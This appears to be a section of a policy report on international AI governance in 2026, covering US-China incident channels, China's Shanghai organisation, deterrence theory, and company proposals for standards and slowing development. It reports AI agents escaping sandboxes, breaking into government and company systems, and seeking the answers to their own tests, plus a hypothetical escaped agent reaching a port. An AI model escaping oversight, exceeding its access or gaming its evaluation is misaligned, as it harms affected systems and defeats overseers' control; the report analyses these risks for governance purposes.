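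That belief explains much of the American position. If the winner takes everything, the leader has the most to lose from a rule that slows everyone down. The administration also objects on principle. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the September summit the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen Trump added that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The objection of principle is stronger against a body that could overrule Washington than against a treaty, which would bind the United States only if it ratified.

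Trump has accepted some limits on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' "Trump says AI risks can be managed..." (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). These remarks leave room for a narrow deal with Beijing but very little for a new institution.

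Domestic American rules are also light. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what officials should evaluate during that time. Company executives have also signed a commitment at the White House. But a government that does not license its developers would struggle to promise another government that those developers will stay below a limit.

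The United States does form coalitions to secure supplies. Pax Silica, its programme for chips, AI equipment and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June. Its founding declaration is non-binding and does not regulate the models that companies train on those chips.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi proposed in 2023, supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. In July 2025 China also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

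Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Others, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua also reported that, three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify and the organisation now had 38 founding members. The ministry was still working to make the organisation operational.

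*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The description includes no inspections, limits on AI training or penalties. In November the ministry's spokesman stressed practical help for the Global South, which suggests that the organisation will mainly distribute benefits and train people.

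In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore find China's offer more attractive than a safety regulator.

It is less clear whether the organisation strengthens the UN or competes with it. António Guterres attended the signing and called the body a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build alternative institutions. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation is independent of the UN, and China initiated and hosts it. If the organisation later writes technical standards, countries that use Chinese models might adopt those standards without a General Assembly vote.

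Open models are part of the same offer. A country with no frontier developer can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, without an American company's permission. But a developer cannot see how others use a downloaded model, so it may never learn of an incident it would otherwise have to report.

### Two versions of one agreement

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the subject again with Chinese officials just before the September summit and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Each government then published its own account of what the presidents had agreed.

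The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses almost the same wording but calls the technology AI and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". This item is seventh of the eight on the Chinese list.

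The difference in vocabulary matters more than the difference in dates. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. If the American term means AI in general, the two channels have the same scope. But the American wording, unlike the Chinese, could lead an official who reads "SI incidents" in the older sense to conclude that the channel covers only systems far beyond human ability, and not an ordinary agent that escapes from a test.

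Neither statement defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Both statements are political commitments without penalties or a procedure for disputes.

### What Shenzhen added

The November meeting produced mostly spoken understandings. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

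On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main results of the trip. No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement (Voice of America, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026). Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

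In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer promise. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent's version covers every military decision, including those of ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. It is unwritten and does not specify whether a person must approve each shot or whether officers can say a human is "involved" because someone switched the system on.

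The United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The summit also covered tariffs, farm exports and a trade truce due to expire in January. Because AI safety is one item in a larger bargain, a dispute over the other items could stall work on it.

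### What made the Cold War channels work

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a pair of teleprinters linking Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and Soviet leaders broadcast one of them on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that required each to keep its end of a direct link running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An annex specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio circuit, and operators tested the line every hour. In the 1967 Middle East war President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack.

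The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents set out when each side had to use the link, which the memorandum had not done. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these created the same risk. The side whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each side also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

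The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more frequent problem. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, sometimes with guns aimed at the other ship, and a few had collided. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks and required three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. The two navies administered it and exchanged information on incidents through naval attachés. Their officers met every year to review incidents and continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

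| | 1963 hotline | 1971 nuclear accidents | 1972 incidents at sea | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Left to the leaders | Listed events that could cause a war | Collisions, dangerous manoeuvres and exercises | "Incidents", undefined |
| **Operator** | Terminals serving the heads of government | Mainly the hotline | The two navies | Not named |
| **Deadline** | Prompt delivery | Immediate for accidents, advance notice for launches | Three to five days before dangerous activities | None |
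| **Review** | No fixed meetings | Consultations, without a fixed date | Every year | None specified, though the AI dialogue could do it |

The AI channel is less developed than the 1963 hotline because its published terms specify a subject but no terminal and no one with a duty to answer. The lack of a duty to answer is a serious gap in dealings with China. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call between the defence ministers, although their ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. China and the United States have promised a separate memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". It could supply named officers, but AI incidents often begin in private companies, where military duty officers have no access.

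Bessent's proposed trigger, a threat to national security, would let each government decide that an embarrassing incident did not qualify. The 1971 list was better because it named events that officers could recognise. A similar list for AI could include the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an agent outside its developer's control that reaches a computer system in the other country.

### From a monitoring team to the other government

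Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and one escapes its sandbox and gets into the control system of a Chinese port. The company's monitoring team sees unusual traffic at two in the morning. Five things have to happen for a useful warning to reach the port, and each depends on a different legal duty.

| Step | Duty it needs | Who must create it |
|---|---|---|
| The team detects the escape | Developers must monitor internal tests and keep logs | American law |
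| The company reports it | A named agency must receive a report within hours | American law |
| The agency establishes the facts | It must be able to demand logs and order the company to stop the agent | American law |
| Washington warns Beijing | Each government must notify the other at once, even before it is sure of the cause | Bilateral agreement |
| Beijing warns the port | Officials must pass on the warning, and the operator must act on it | Chinese law |

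Existing law falls far short of the second step. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face lasted five days, so a similar incident could end well before the 15-day deadline. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law might not cover an agent that only copied the port's files. The ordinary report also goes to the state's emergency office, which has no channel to the Chinese government.

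China may learn of the intrusion first. Its 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious ones. Beijing could then find an unexplained attack from an American address while Washington still knew nothing about it. A channel would be most useful in this situation, which requires a duty to answer questions as well as to send warnings.

General international law helps a little with the fourth step. By analogy with the *Corfu Channel* case, an American government that knew of the escaped agent and kept silent might be responsible for the damage. But this gives officials a reason not to find out. A reporting law would remove the excuse of ignorance. A bilateral rule that a prompt warning is not an admission of fault would make officials more willing to send one.

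The hypothetical case also assumes that a monitoring team exists. If someone in a third country had run an open Chinese model on a rented server, the developer could not have monitored its use. Only the server's owner or the victim could have raised the alarm, so a complete system would also need duties for cloud companies.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that states need a treaty to restrain one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe a situation in which no state tries to gain dominance through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Rivals can begin with espionage and covert interference with a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and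 finally bomb the data centre. The paper argues that the major powers are already in roughly this position, and recommends making it more stable through clear warnings about escalation, data centres far from cities, and some mutual inspection. It also recommends controls that keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and investment in domestic chipmaking.

In the payoff table in the first section, an unanswered lead is worth 5, mutual restraint 3, and a contested race 1. If sabotage turns an unanswered lead back into a contested race with probability *q*, racing brings an average of 5 − 4*q*. That is less than the payoff from mutual restraint only if *q* exceeds one half, meaning that sabotage works more often than not.

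Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival could miss the decisive advance or see a threat where there is none. A better algorithm, for example, doesn't require new buildings that satellites could photograph. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information. Frontier projects involve large data centres and many employees, which give spies many possible sources of information. This reply is reasonable for a project that depends on enormous training runs, but less so for one whose main advantage is a secret method.

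The threshold for sabotage is also hard to define. Defenders of the strategy suggest acting when AI begins to improve AI with little human help, but AI already does so much of the leading companies' coding and research that the change is gradual. A nervous government might strike early, and a confident one might never see a moment at which to stop.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for a peacetime strike against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The target might be a private building in a nuclear-armed state. The strategy's supporters answer that covert cyber operations would come first and that the mere possibility of escalation discourages both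 sides. But a state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread out and bury its computers and hide its progress, which would make an agreement that relies on inspections harder to reach.

Deterrence also makes the incident channel more necessary. If states expect sabotage, they could mistake a cooling failure in a data centre, or an agent that escapes by accident, for an attack. The companies would have no formal part in the decisions, although their data centres would be the targets.

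### Does a two-power deal help or replace a wider one?

The practical case for starting with the United States and China is that they have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the panel's sample, and neither would accept limits that did not also bind the other. Two governments can also settle technical details faster than 193. A draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence also gives the two countries the leading role. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

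Other countries would still bear part of the risk. The July break-in hit a French-American company, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database. A channel between the United States and China does not give France or Australia a right to be warned. The two leading powers might also agree on rules that suit their own developers and then treat the matter as settled.

Smaller countries have not yet chosen a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the agreement on China's organisation in July. Such countries could press both powers for the same protection, especially if they host data centres or supply materials for chips.

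The Incidents at Sea agreement is a precedent for widening a deal between two powers. Britain signed a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and West Germany, France, Italy and Canada followed before the end of the decade. They could copy it easily because the rules were public and did not depend on a summit bargain. If Washington and Beijing published their definition of an AI incident and their deadlines for reporting one, other governments could adopt the same terms. The two could also agree from the start to warn any third country whose systems an escaped agent has reached.

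## The standards forum proposed by the AI companies

In 2023 OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect AI projects. By 2026 it wanted a forum, led by the United States, that would set safety standards and give access to frontier models to the countries and companies that followed them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have put forward their own versions, and since September OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed ways to slow development down. In December 2026 the forum was still only a proposal. The companies had made more progress on plans for their own standards body, with no government involved, and several of them had signed a one-page promise at the White House.

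### From an inspectorate to a forum

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the original plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three founders also suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year. They did not propose stopping development, which they thought would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

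Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI that could respond quickly as circumstances changed, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May OpenAI backed a governance body that the United States would lead and China would join. Its reported tasks, which did not include inspection, were safety benchmarks, shared information about risks and coordinated policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

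*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan for American law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, also proposes a weaker authority than the one the company described in 2023. It leaves decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one company. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and could do so without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

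Altman raised the idea of the forum on 17 June at Evian in France, where leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. He was the first of the executives to speak. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters afterwards that democratic countries could work together on standards, which he hoped would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). His description did not cover China, which was a member in the version reported in May.

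The mention of access came a week after the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of security concerns. The other governments present had just seen how quickly the United States could take away their access to a frontier model.

### Members, tasks and the reward of access

Altman made the proposal public in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main points. The forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman also wanted it to act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and protect the labs from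 commercial pressure to race.

The outline describes the forum as "US-led", which suggests an American chair, but it does not specify whether each member has a vote, whether companies are among the "others", or who decides whether a member has broken a standard. Of Altman's three models, the IAEA sends inspectors, international aviation rules rely on audits of governments, and the bodies that set financial standards mostly have no legal power. The outline includes no inspectors, so the forum most resembles the financial bodies. At Evian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also compared it to one of these, the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and its members include China.

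The most original part of the plan is its condition for access to the best models. A country's businesses and public services could use these models once the forum confirmed that the country had adopted the standards, and would lose them if the country stopped complying. This would be a serious penalty for a country whose hospitals and software companies had come to depend on American models.

The reward is limited, however, because a country that loses access can download an open Chinese model, which may be some months behind the frontier but good enough for most purposes. The forum also could not promise access on its own authority. The US Commerce Department's order in June overrode the expectations of Anthropic's customers, and another order could do the same to a member in good standing unless Washington gave up some of its control over exports.

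Most importantly, the threat of losing access to frontier models can pressure their users but not the companies that build them. OpenAI, for example, does not need permission to use its own model. A developer that ignored the standards would suffer only if member countries stopped buying from it or suppliers stopped selling it chips, and Altman's outline provides for neither.

By September, OpenAI also wanted the standards to cover slowing development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for countries to adopt compatible ways of testing models, limiting their dangers, keeping people in charge and deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He also wanted Congress to pass compulsory safety rules and the industry to set voluntary standards "with or without government support". Two weeks later, Altman made the case for common standards to the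 Security Council.

### Hassabis's regulator and Amodei's evaluators

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked at Evian for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). In July he added that the body should test the most powerful systems before public release. The industry would supply most of the money, because large-scale tests need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the three companies' joint project to this proposal.

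Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. Most of its power comes from the state. American law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules, and a broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public.

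Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

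OpenAI has also helped to found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into specific criteria that third parties can check. This work is necessary because a regulator in Tokyo can rely on an assessment from London only if it knows which model the assessors tested, which tools the model could use and how hard the assessors tried to bring out its abilities. Appia cannot require anyone to be assessed against its criteria.

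Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the wish for common rules, and at Evian urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". But he has argued for something closer to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before it can carry passengers. He also wants outsiders to see much more than a finished model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three steps:

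1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, for example from the evaluation group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as the model.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
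3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The idea has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. It would also catch more than Hassabis's pre-release test, which would have come too late for the July break-in at Hugging Face.

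Global coordination is the weakest part of Amodei's plan. He wants to pace development without giving up America's lead, and to have the United States work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" on chips. Each aim makes sense for the United States, but to China, a slowdown that preserved the American lead and kept the chip controls would look much like a continuation of the race. China would need some other benefit to accept it.

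The companies also disagree about domestic law. Under OpenAI's June plan, a federal law on frontier safety would override state laws on the same risks. Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses the passages in which he takes these positions. The outcome matters abroad too, because the rules the United States adopts would probably become the starting point for a forum that it led.

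### Proposals to slow down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the July break-in. He fears that within six to twelve months, agents as badly aligned as the ones in that incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An extra year or two would let researchers study the models that already misbehave. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them.

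In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader duty to pace the frontier. He does not want a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

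Anthropic has started to act on these principles on its own. It delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Six weeks is a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's proposal came out on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's sequel. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can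 still monitor what models do. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested a cap on yearly growth. The new proposal would instead let a company move quickly from one limit to the next, but make it wait at each until its safeguards were ready.

Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. This is again the prisoner's dilemma, here described by leaders of a company that faces it.

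Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, even if their motives are good. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support, and OpenAI, in its June plan, asks for legal certainty when developers work together on safety. So even if every company wanted to slow down, they might need a government's permission to do it together.

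### Perplexity as a limit on capability

An agreed limit needs a number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity uses only the probabilities *p* that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Over a text of *N* tokens,

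perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ), where *n* = *N*.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model gives the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 every time, the average is −ln 0.25, or about 1.386, and the perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is always 0.5, the average is about 0.693 and the perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. A model that gives the correct token 0.9 and then 0.1 scores about 3.3, although its probabilities also average 0.5.

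Researchers usually quote the average itself, which they call the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, had a loss of about 0.99 on private code that OpenAI keeps out of its training data. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. In terms of perplexity, that is a drop from 2.7 to 2.1. A difference of 0.23 in loss separates a chatbot that often got school algebra wrong from a system that does original mathematics. Negotiators would have to define the test very carefully, because a measurement error of 0.02 would be nearly a tenth of that difference.

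The measure has strengths. It comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers can use it to forecast how capable the model will be. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, which provides a long record for comparison.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have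 allowed both.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is reasonable because a model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend, and the agents in the July break-in were looking for the answers to their own test.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. Whatever its ability, a model scores better on tidy, repetitive code than on unusual code. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. The same method could not solve the problem of GPT-4o and o1.

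Perplexity would therefore work better as one of several measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are closer to what worries Amodei, but checking them would take someone inside the company, because an outsider cannot work them out from a finished model. This is another argument for embedded evaluators.

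Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, because critics could hold a company to the figures it publishes, but for now each company would be judging its own compliance.

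### How a club makes its standards bite

Standards without legal force can still be powerful, as the Financial Action Task Force shows. The G7 founded it in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Under its forty recommendations, governments should, for instance, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The task force has about forty members, but regional bodies apply the same recommendations to most other countries, bringing the total to more than 200 jurisdictions.

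The task force enforces its standards through mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit to see whether officials and banks apply them, and grade both the laws and how well they are applied. Members discuss the experts' report and publish it. A country with serious failings usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, it may go on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, with an agreed plan for getting off it. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the task force asks all countries to take extra precautions or impose countermeasures against them.

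The task force itself then does very little. Banks check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or refuse them, because regulators can fine banks for handling dirty money. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

The Basel Committee, which sets rules for banks, relies on national regulators instead. Central bankers founded it in 1974 after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. Its Basel III rules, written after the 2008 crisis, require a bank to fund at least 4.5 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk, with shareholders' money. The committee cannot impose these rules, but its members put them into national law. The members also agreed in 1992 that a country may refuse entry to a foreign bank if its home country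 supervises it too weakly, so a bank that wants to expand abroad has a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues applied this logic to AI by proposing a scheme for certifying states. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. If one reckless developer caused a country to lose its certificate, every exporter there would have a reason to demand better regulation.

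The ban on imports has become impractical, because more than a billion people use AI and few products are probably made without it. The ban on chip exports is more practical, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. These companies and the large cloud providers could fill the role that banks have in finance, provided that their own governments punished them for supplying uncertified developers.

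Clubs like these find it easier to discipline outsiders and small members than their founders. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but it never went on the grey list, partly because its other results were good. The United States also missed the January 2023 start date for the last part of Basel III. The imbalance would be greater in AI, because if the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to cut themselves off from most of the frontier models they use.

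### The promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" as the US government does, to mean AI in general. President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

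Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that the accord encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said this committee is the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. US House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be.

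The accord includes Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Declaration in November. It also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger measures. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

| | Altman's forum | Companies' standards authority | White House accord | Financial Action Task Force |
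|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Participating states and companies, with unclear legal force | Companies that join | Its signatories, morally | Governments, politically, and banks through national law |
| **Who decides** | Led by the United States, voting rules open | The companies | Each company | Member governments, by consensus |
| **Who checks** | Independent experts | Certified auditors | Auditors who report to the company's board | Experts from other countries |
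| **What a violator faces** | Loss of access to models | Not yet settled | Nothing specified | A public listing and costlier finance |
| **Where companies sit** | Possibly among the members | In charge | As signatories | Consulted, without a vote |

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Brookings also describes the standards proposal as self-serving, because a single set of global rules would save the companies money. Amodei responds that competition can also improve safety, because rivals copy Anthropic's good practices when those practices help it recruit. He also says the company has often given up revenue for its mission.

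OpenAI's record on reporting is poor. On 9 September Lehane wrote that companies should have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into. OpenAI had known since August that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal. It told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed, so honest self-reporting would not have helped in those cases.

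Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere later signed the Paris Declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but he questions who should draft the rules, who has a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Lehane replies that strict requirements should apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable models, not to start-ups. Lehane also argues that public rules would reduce the leading companies' power, because those companies now largely set their own rules.

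A threshold spares small companies, but it helps a company like Cohere less if that company tries to catch up. Once it reached the frontier, it would have to meet standards its rivals had written and perhaps pass tests by auditors they had certified. FINRA partly remedies this problem because a public regulator has to approve its rules.

Most countries would have no say in the forum. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, noted that Altman's article did not mention the UN, although the first UN dialogue on AI was about to open in Geneva. They think companies should be heard but "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed". Altman did write that everyone on Earth should benefit from AI and decide how best to use it, but a country can benefit from one model without having any influence over how dangerous the next one will be.

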